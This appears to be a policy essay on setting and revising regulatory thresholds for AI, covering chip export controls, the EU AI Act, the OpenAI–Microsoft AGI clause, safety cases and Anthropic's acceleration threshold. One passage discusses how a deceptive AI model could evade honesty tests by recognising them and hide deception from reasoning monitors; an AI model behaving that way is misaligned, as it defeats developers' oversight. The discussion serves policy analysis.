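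The bunching test is much less useful when there are few cases. If a curve predicts two AI models just under a compute threshold and a regulator finds four, a count of four or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. The test also can't detect drift, because drift doesn't involve anyone trying to stay below the threshold.

### Random audits

A random audit can detect both problems. The regulator picks cases at random, including cases that the rule exempts, and examines the target concept directly with the method it trusts most, even if that method is slow and expensive. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns at random for a similar reason. Audits prompted by suspicion mostly reveal the kinds of evasion that inspectors already suspected.

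Suppose the town that inspects only restaurants with 50 or more seats has 1,000 smaller ones. It sends inspectors to 100 of these at random, and they find eight that are dangerously crowded. The best estimate is that the rule misses 80 such restaurants, with a plausible range of about 40 to 150. If the inspectors had found none, the true number could still be as high as 30.

The location of the errors helps to identify their cause. If seven of the eight restaurants have between 45 and 49 seats, their owners are probably removing chairs. If the eight are spread across all sizes, drift is more likely.

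For AI, the regulator could sample models below the compute threshold and give them the dangerous-capability tests that larger models have to take. It would learn most by sampling more heavily near the threshold and correcting its estimate for the uneven sampling. The legislature has to provide for such audits in the original law, because a regulator usually has no power over companies that the threshold exempts.

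### Looking for loopholes before a rule takes effect

Regulators can find some failures earlier by inviting outsiders to design cases that fall outside a draft definition but keep the dangerous property. The best testers know the industry but don't work for a company that the rule would cover, since such a company may gain more by keeping a loophole to itself. Paying for each loophole would give testers a reason to disclose what they find.

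Publishing a draft also warns the people it is meant to restrict. When the United States limited exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, companies complained that the government should have consulted them more beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, but that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. It had issued the limits as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards, and received 43 responses on 78 topics.

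A small group working confidentially for two weeks would have avoided most of the stockpiling. It would probably also have found the biggest loophole in the 2022 limits, because the American chip maker Nvidia was selling a product that used it about a month after the rule appeared.

### Fifteen years of computer export limits

The United States had already had years of discouraging experience with limits on computer exports. The target concept was a computer that could help a hostile country design nuclear weapons or missiles. The proxy was speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence for computers above the limit. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain that controlling exports was fairly simple at first, when the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made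 almost all of them. From 1996 onward, the limits in the table are those for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers are rare |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Faster machines are in commercial use |
| 1996 | 7,000 | An official study has found lower limits too costly to enforce |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | Linked ordinary computers can already reach about 70,000 |
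| February 2000 | 20,000 | The government has promised a review every six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Manufacturers expect to sell a 26,000 MTOPS machine within months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The government cites linked computers as a reason |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | A popular type of server reaches about 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about ten years, but raising it could not fix the main problem, which was that by the late 1990s engineers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that worked as one machine. A buyer who couldn't get a licence for one fast computer could buy many slower ones that needed no licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, called the system ineffective for this reason and included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Universities and companies built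 clusters because they were cheap, so the limit failed mostly through drift rather than gaming, although a congressional committee reported that Chinese users were also linking cheaper machines. Officials at an American nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the limit may still have inconvenienced foreign laboratories somewhat.

GAO also found that the government measured the wrong thing when it revised the limit. The law required the president to report on every military use that a higher limit would make possible. A study for the government had listed 172 such uses on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of them. The report relied mainly on manufacturers' forecasts of what they would soon sell. Such forecasts are relevant because they help show which computers are hard to control, and restricting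 a machine that anybody can buy elsewhere achieves little. However, the report gave Congress almost no information about which computers were dangerous.

Experts had noticed the failure long before the government replaced the measure. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls, and three more reports in 2000 and 2001 recommended dropping it. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls, but kept them because Congress had written them into a statute. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, also had to agree to a new formula, and did so only in December 2005.

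The replacement took effect in April 2006. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an exporter adds up the speed of each processor in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, multiplied by a weight:

adjusted performance = sum of (weight × speed).

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for other processors. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and suit weapons research especially well. With a limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion. The old formula also counted short, low-precision operations, which cheap processors did quickly for video and sound, so it could overstate their capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

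This improved the ranking of individual machines but did not stop anyone from building a cluster. The government had instead narrowed its aim to expensive specialised computers that foreign buyers couldn't easily copy, and set a limit that accounted for clusters already running in China. That was probably the right decision, but it gave up part of the original purpose.

The same document records a smaller mistake. Officials raised the main limit several times but repeatedly forgot to update a separate limit of 500 MTOPS in another export regulation, which governed how long they could take to process an application. Drafters can prevent such mistakes by stating a threshold once and having every other provision refer to it.

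### The limits on AI chips

The October 2022 limits applied to chips instead of whole computers. A chip needed an export licence for China only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a computing power of 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips.

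Nvidia's A100 chip exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. In November 2022 the company confirmed that it was selling a new version in China, the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called it the first reported American chip made to follow the new rules. The A800's link speed was 400 GB/s, and its other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia later did the same with its stronger H100, reportedly cutting the link speed by about half to make the H800 (Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*).

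| Chip | Computing power | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence under October 2022 limits? | Licence under October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | About half the H100's | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either number. It chose link speed, which was easier to sacrifice because a slower link takes away little of what the buyer wants. Suppose training a model on A100s takes 100 days, including 10 days when the chips are exchanging data. At 400 GB/s, the exchange takes 15 days, so the whole run takes 105. A developer could make up the difference with about 5 per cent more chips. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s.

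In October 2023 the government removed link speed from the test. A chip now needed a licence if its computing power was 4,800 or more, regardless of its link speed. Export Compliance Daily quotes the official reason, that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Computing power is much harder to design around because it is most of what the customer pays for. A manufacturer can get under the limit only by selling a chip that does less work.

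Removing link speed from the rule would still have let companies avoid it by using a larger number of smaller chips with the same total power, a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes. The new rule therefore added performance density, which is computing power divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An A100 has an area of 826 mm² and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a computing power of 2,496, well under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 6.0. The rule required a licence for any chip with a computing power of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covered both halves.

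A second tier covered less dense chips. A chip with a computing power of 2,496 could escape it only if its circuits covered more than 1,560 mm², almost twice the largest area that standard equipment can print in one piece. In practice, this kept ordinary single-piece chips below 2,400.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a computing power of 2,368, just 1.3 per cent below that level. It also kept very fast memory, which the rule did not limit and which matters a great deal when a trained model answers users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, but a few months later it agreed to allow sales. The new measure still worked better than the old one, because the H20 had only about 15 per cent of an H100's computing power, while the A800 had all the computing power of the chip it replaced.

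Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, promised that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Regulators took about eleven months to ban the A800, one such redesign, which was slower than Raimondo promised but much faster than they had revised the computer limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security could change the numbers itself, without asking Congress or 39 other governments. The new rule generally took effect on 17 November 2023, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the government waived the usual 30-day wait so that the ban on the A800 and H800 took effect within a week of the announcement.

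The US government loosened the rules in January 2026. Officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence for an advanced chip going to China. They now consider applications case by case if the chip's computing power is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, a level that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) compares to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters still need a licence, as Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* notes, and an independent US laboratory must verify the chip's performance. The MI325X has a computing power of about 20,900, just below the limit. The government seems to have set the limit to fit chips already on sale, so the narrow margin is probably not a sign of gaming, though it normally would be.

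Chinese companies could use chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country or buying chips through a subsidiary there. Quartz (2026) reports that the American government issued guidance in 2026 that the licence requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a further rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. These gaps concern who uses a chip and where, so a better measure of the chip itself would not have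 closed them.

### Should an AI threshold rise or fall?

The computer limit rose a thousandfold, while Anthropic and some Californian legislators want the compute threshold for AI models to fall. Either change can make sense, depending on what the law targets. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the law targets a fixed level of danger, but the threshold should rise with the largest training runs if the law targets the few most advanced models.

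*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, leans towards the second view. It cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although legislators meant to cover only a handful. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it regularly.

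The proposal aims to keep the category small and to tie it to dangerous capabilities, but these aims could conflict. If 200 models could help someone make a biological weapon, a category of ten would leave out most of the dangerous models. Defences might have improved by then, which would be a reason to regulate fewer models, but the number of models alone would not be a reason.

### Methods of revision

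Once legislators have settled the direction, they can change the number in several ways. The table compares these by speed, how well firms can plan ahead, and when lobbyists have the best opportunity to influence the change.

| Method | Speed | Predictability | Best opportunity for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Slow, if the legislature must then act | Good: firms know when a change may come | Each review |
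| Delegated power | Days to months | Fair, if the law limits the size of each change | Any time, at the agency |
| Automatic indexing | Immediate | Very good | When the legislature writes the formula |
| Threshold relative to the frontier | Immediate | Poor: a firm's duties depend on its rivals | Disputes over who is at the frontier |
| Expiry clause | Only on the expiry date | Poor as the date approaches | Each renewal |

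California's SB 53 requires a state department to reassess the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that American agencies often treat mandatory reviews as a formality, though such reviews often work well in other countries. For the computer limits, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) repeats a commitment to review the policy every six months. The government did keep raising the limit, but the measure itself no longer worked. A review should therefore have to consider whether to replace the proxy as well as where to set the threshold.

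The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold by itself, for example because algorithms or chips have become more efficient, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. Using this delegated power is much quicker than passing a new law, but the Commission has to choose to do so. In August 2026 the threshold was still the original 10²⁵.

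Automatic indexing updates a threshold without anyone having to act, but the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose a legislature had set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and indexed it to improvements in algorithms. Using Ho and colleagues' range of 5 to 14 months per halving, the threshold after three years would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the slow end and about 7 × 10²³ at the fast end, a 25-fold difference. An index for the computer limits would also have been wrong. If the limit of 195 MTOPS had doubled every two years from 1991, following a common version of Moore's law, it would have been about 8,800 in 2002, when the government chose 190,000.

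A threshold relative to the frontier avoids forecasting. The AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, although its presumption that a model has them rests on a fixed number. But as the frontier advances, a relative threshold stops covering models that are as dangerous as ever. If a law covered every model within 10 points of the best score on some index, and the best score rose by 13 points a year, a model that had just set the record would fall outside the law after about nine months. A developer would also struggle to know its duties if a competitor was about to release a much better model or was keeping a stronger one secret.

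An expiry clause forces a decision by ending the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the rule must then find a majority to keep it, whereas before its opponents needed one to change it, so opponents can win by delaying. The clause may also fail to end the rule. When the American export control statute expired in 2001, presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new statute in 2018.

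For AI compute thresholds, giving an agency limited power to revise the rule seems the best of these options. The law could let the agency raise or lower the number by up to a factor of ten, as the rule's purpose requires, and leave changes to the proxy or the exemptions to the legislature. It could also require the agency to act, or explain publicly why not, whenever a random audit found that the rule was missing more than a set share of dangerous models. To balance speed against predictability, when the agency lowers the threshold, the lightest duty, such as notifying the regulator, could apply at once and the expensive ones six months later. Export controls are harder because buyers can use any notice period to stockpile.

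Frequent revision still gives lobbyists more chances to weaken a proxy, sometimes without changing its number. The Center for Data Innovation reports that in March 2026, amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed its clause on distilled models in favour of California's wording. Matching another state's law makes compliance easier, but here it also reopened a known gap. Regulated companies usually have the best information about their future products, so an agency can't ignore them. It can publish what they tell it and explain how each change affects the target concept. Someone outside the agency should then check the explanation, as GAO did when it counted the military uses missing from the president's report.

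## What should happen when no adequate proxy exists?

Revising a threshold or replacing a proxy helps only if a better number exists. Sometimes every candidate fails on validity, resistance to manipulation or timing. For example, a law might be about AI models that would deceive their developers if the models had something to gain.

| Candidate proxy | Does it track deception? | How easily can a developer move it? | When is it available? |
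|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an honesty test | Poorly, if the model recognises the test | Easily, by training on similar tests | Before release |
| Signs of deception in the model's written reasoning | Fairly well, but less so as models reason without writing | Easily, by training the model not to write such things | Before release |
| Deceptions found in real use | Well, for the ones people notice | With some difficulty, by keeping poor records | After the harm |
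| Training compute | Hardly at all | With difficulty | Before training |

None of these is good enough to trigger expensive duties. But the alternatives to a proxy lead to mistakes too, so a legislature should abandon a bad proxy only if something else would do better. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, and a proxy misses one harmful model, at a cost of $50 million, and wrongly covers four safe ones, at $1 million each, for a total of $54 million. Having experts review every model costs $20 million a year. If the experts miss a harmful model only once in five years and wrongly cover one safe model a year, the total averages $31 million a year, so the review is better. If a missed model cost only $5 million, the proxy would cost $9 million a year and the review $22 million, so the legislature should keep the proxy.

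### Rules without a number

A legislature can write the target concept directly into law, such as by banning the release of models that make mass killing much easier, and let courts judge each case afterwards. The Sherman Act works this way. But courts have worked out what that Act means over more than a century of competition cases, and a law about a few AI developers and very rare disasters would produce hardly any cases. Damages beyond what a company is worth also add no deterrence, so a company worth $10 billion has no more to lose from causing $1 trillion of harm than from causing $10 billion.

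A precautionary default covers every case until somebody shows that it is safe. Most countries regulate new medicines this way. The weakness is the harm done by false alarms, which is easy to overlook because patients harmed by a bad drug are much more visible than patients who died waiting for a good one. Companies also have a strong reason to lobby for exemptions, and each exemption needs its own definition.

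Process and disclosure duties don't require classifying models. They require every developer to keep records, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, whether or not its models are dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting harmful incidents partly because existing regulators may already have the powers to deal with what the reports reveal. Companies can also disclose several indicators without setting a limit on any of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

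A company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A legislature can also decline to regulate the concept for now. It can still ban specific acts, such as stealing a model or using one to commit fraud, and set a date to revisit the question. Waiting is sensible if the harm would be small or reversible and better measurements are on the way. But the harm may occur before those measurements are available, or so many businesses may depend on the absence of a rule by the review date that the legislature can no longer pass one.

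### Designation under the EU's AI Act

Regulators can combine a numerical threshold with official designation. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel must give reasons for its alert, and it can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

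Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related quantities such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
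- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there can use it
- the number of registered end-users

Nearly all of these are proxies, and several would fail badly as thresholds. The Annex treats them only as evidence and does not fix their weights, so a developer can't avoid designation by changing just one of them. The power to designate could be useful for models like DeepSeek's R1, which was well below the threshold but had benchmark results that would have supported designation. The two criteria about users would have been less reliable for R1, because people can download an open-weight model without registering.

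Designation also reduces the reward for staying under the threshold. In the chemical example, firms with up to 120 units hid stock to save £10,000. If officials designated half the firms that escaped, hiding would save only £5,000 on average, and the break-even point would fall to 110 units. This works only if firms believe that officials will use the power, so a regulator that never designates anybody does not change the incentive.

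A developer can contest a designation, just as it can contest the presumption for models above the threshold. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts, though a lawsuit does not normally suspend the decision.

These rights reasonably address the worry about legal certainty, but not the main weakness, which is that designation is slow. Somebody has to notice the model, gather evidence and write a decision that will withstand a court challenge, while the model may already be in use. If its weights are open, nobody can recall the copies once the model is designated.

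### "AGI" in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, made commercial rights depend on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle those rights.

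In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a very poor proxy for general intelligence, since a company could earn that much from an ordinary product that sold well, or build AGI and give it away. It makes more sense if the purpose was to ensure that investors got their return before they lost their rights. Even then, the test reportedly depended on the ability to generate profits, so the companies could have argued about a forecast long before anyone earned the money.

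OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the two companies had agreed to have "an independent expert panel" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRadar noted that OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. But the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, and the announcement did not explain who would choose the panel's members or what definition of AGI they would use.

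The choice of definition could have settled the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on the range of a system's abilities, on human intelligence tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Judging it under an economic definition required evidence about whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may since have changed. The panel would still have had to choose between the definitions, and its members could not have worked out from their expertise in AI which one Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to.

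The October agreement already made less depend on the panel's verdict, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the verdict would still end revenue sharing, and would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods if it came before the end of 2030. The contract also used limits on compute as a stopgap proxy until the experts ruled. These limits would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it.

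In April 2026 the companies removed most of what remained of the old arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. The announcement does not mention the panel or the research rights, so those parts could survive in the contract. As of late 2026, though, the main payments and licences depend on dates.

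Dates were a good solution because the companies mostly needed to divide money, and they could do that without knowing what AGI is. A law about dangerous models can't use dates this way, since nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator writes it, and a regulator or reviewer decides whether it is convincing. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits new technology because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which measurements matter. The operator has to identify the dangers and show that it has dealt with them.

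Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy set safety levels with specific lists of required controls, which the company now considers "overly rigid" for future models. The policy now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that, for example, its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues its case on misaligned models in eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

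An argument with many steps can look stronger than it is. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 66 per cent chance of holding. This calculation does not fully apply to Anthropic's case, because some of its claims back others up. For example, the company argues that if a dangerous tendency goes unnoticed, its safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the damage. A reviewer has to work out which claims the conclusion depends on and which only provide backup.

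An argument can also fail when its conclusion is right. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents and poorly chosen questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. A regulator that judged only the written argument would have rejected a model that was probably safe in this respect, which is the right result if developers must prove that their models are safe.

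### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and applying it takes a great deal of judgement even though it contains a number. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

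Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The company has to compare the new pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

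Anthropic has had trouble finding a measure for this. The October 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, compared growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model with the average from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic revised the test again in April 2026 and in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

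Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, trace what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version adds that it may plausibly exceed 2 |
| 26 October | In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
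| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened once, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic states that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold by itself, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amended filing declares the threshold met |

Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A good reason to allow this is that analysts may need months of observations to confirm that progress has sped up. Suppose progress doubles in speed on 1 January, a new model appears every three months, and analysts need three models to be sure that the trend has changed. They will be sure at the end of September, when the company will have made,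 in nine months, as much progress as would have taken 18 at the old rate.

METR's evidence was mostly about the past. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa adds that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In the main analysis, scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

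Even a firm figure of 2 would not have settled whether Anthropic had met its own test. METR's baseline may have been a slow period for the company, whereas the policy uses the company's fastest period. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which counts towards the threshold only because the policy requires AI to be "substantially", not entirely, responsible for the acceleration.

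People who knew the subject well disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had done so by 15 July, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. From figures in the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in November that it had been. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had seen only the public version of the report.

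Outsiders can do little to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which a declaration based on expectation depends on. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

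The reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could well help competitors do the same. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the redacted details without publishing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report, which would compel a similar disclosure.

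It is also unclear how much the declaration changes. The policy commits Anthropic to measures such as logging all critical AI development work and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It only recommends more demanding measures, which are meant for the whole industry. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Because the company based its declaration on future models, it could arguably say that no existing model is highly capable and that the review requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

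### Can judgement be gamed?

A company can often influence an expert's judgement by controlling what the expert sees, although some people favour judgement because a company can't quietly change an opinion the way it can change a number. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a group at the American aviation regulator had to judge how much extra training pilots needed. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the group required simulator sessions. In 2021 the company admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the group about new flight control software. The group had judged honestly, but without the most important fact. The software played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

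An outside evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a similar problem. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited it in and that AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, and the fact that it published that Anthropic had understated its acceleration suggests it did not. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

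A company that writes its own policy can also change the definition. Anthropic narrowed its acceleration threshold on 8 July, a week before METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. The change probably did not decide the August verdict, because it excluded only steady or slowing progress and Anthropic's was speeding up. On the same day, the company reduced access to its unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the information. Both changes may have been sensible, but a law should not let a regulated company make either change unilaterally.

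Safety cases can be easier to game than numbers. A company can commission ten honest analyses of a risk and submit only the most reassuring one. The people who write a bad safety case can also come to believe it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, about a year and a half after contractors had completed its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the case had missed the key dangers, and that the contractor had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Almost everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

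A written argument gives a good reviewer more to check than a number does. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had described the survey. If Anthropic had reported only a risk score of 2 out of 10, METR could not have found the error. Whether a safety case is harder to game than a number therefore depends mostly on the reviewer. A reviewer with full access, relevant expertise and the power to reject the case can make gaming difficult. If the reviewer lacks these, the company is in effect judging its own case, and a crude number that somebody else can measure would be safer.

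If a company can carry on as usual until a panel decides, it profits from every extra month of argument, even without deceiving anyone. The law can reverse this incentive by setting a deadline and applying the duties if the company has not supplied enough evidence by then. It can also let outsiders start a review, as the EU's scientific panel can, so that a case does not wait for an official to take an interest or for the company to declare itself covered.

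### Choosing between the options

The costs of the two kinds of mistake determine how sure a regulator needs to be before it acts. Let *M* be the cost of missing a case, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *p* the probability that the case is covered by the target concept. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

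The time available then narrows the choice, because a panel that needs six months is no use if the harm could happen next week. The costs in the table are invented.

| Example | Missed case | False alarm | Time available | Act if *p* exceeds | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors that might shorten pupils' attention spans | $5m | $50m | Years | 91% | Decline for now and set a review date |
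| A chatbot that gives careless financial advice | $10m | $10m | Years, and courts can award compensation | 50% | A standard judged case by case |
| Withdrawing a model that many hospitals use | $1bn | $1bn | Months | 50% | An expert panel with a deadline |
| An unusually capable model below a compute threshold | $1bn | $50m | Months | 5% | Official designation with a right to contest |
| A new model that might help someone make a virus | $10bn | $100m | Months, before release | 1% | A safety case with an outside reviewer |
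| A much stronger model about to start work on its successor | $10bn | $100m | Days | 1% | A precautionary default, then a review |
| A new kind of AI system whose effects nobody can estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Duties of process and disclosure |

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is the same kind of case as the model about to work on its successor. Suppose METR's figure of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true factor was at least 2 would be about 46 per cent. A company that required 95 per cent confidence would wait until its estimate reached about 2.5, but with the costs in the table it should act once the probability reaches 1 per cent. Even if a false alarm cost $8 billion instead of $100 million, the break-even probability would be 44 per cent, so acting would still be slightly better than waiting. Anthropic was therefore right to let its expectations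 count towards the threshold, but the forecasts behind such a decision should go to someone outside the company with the power to disagree.
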